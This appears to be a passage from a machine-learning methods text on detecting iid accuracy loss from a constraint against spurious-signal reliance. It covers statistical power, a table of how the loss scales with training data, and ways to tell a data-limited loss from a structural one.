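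The test set has to be large enough to detect the loss. Suppose two models are tested on the same 10,000 examples, and exactly one of them is right on 5 per cent of those examples. The difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points, so the team could not reliably detect a loss much smaller than half a point. Variation between seeds adds to this uncertainty.

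If the constraint lowers iid performance, the team can repeat the comparison with different amounts of training data. A loss caused by limited data should shrink towards zero as the data grow, while a loss caused by the constraint itself should level off above zero. The table shows a loss of two points in both cases, assuming that the part due to limited data halves each time the data quadruple.

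| Training examples | Loss if all of it comes from limited data | Loss if one point is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4,000 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 16,000 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 64,000 | 0.25 | 1.1 |

In the first case, more labelled data will help, and self-training on unlabelled data may help. The team should run the stress test again after self-training, because in the digit task much of the reliance on the spurious signal came back along with the accuracy.

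In the second case, the constraint may be removing useful information, or the data may require the signal. The team can try a constraint aimed more directly at reliance, such as pairs of examples that differ only in the signal. If this reduces reliance as much and lowers iid accuracy less, the original constraint was too broad. If every constraint that reduces reliance lowers iid accuracy by about the same amount, even with plenty of data, the most likely explanation is a structural conflict between reducing reliance and keeping iid accuracy. The team then has to decide how much iid accuracy to give up, and should look at the losses for each group first.
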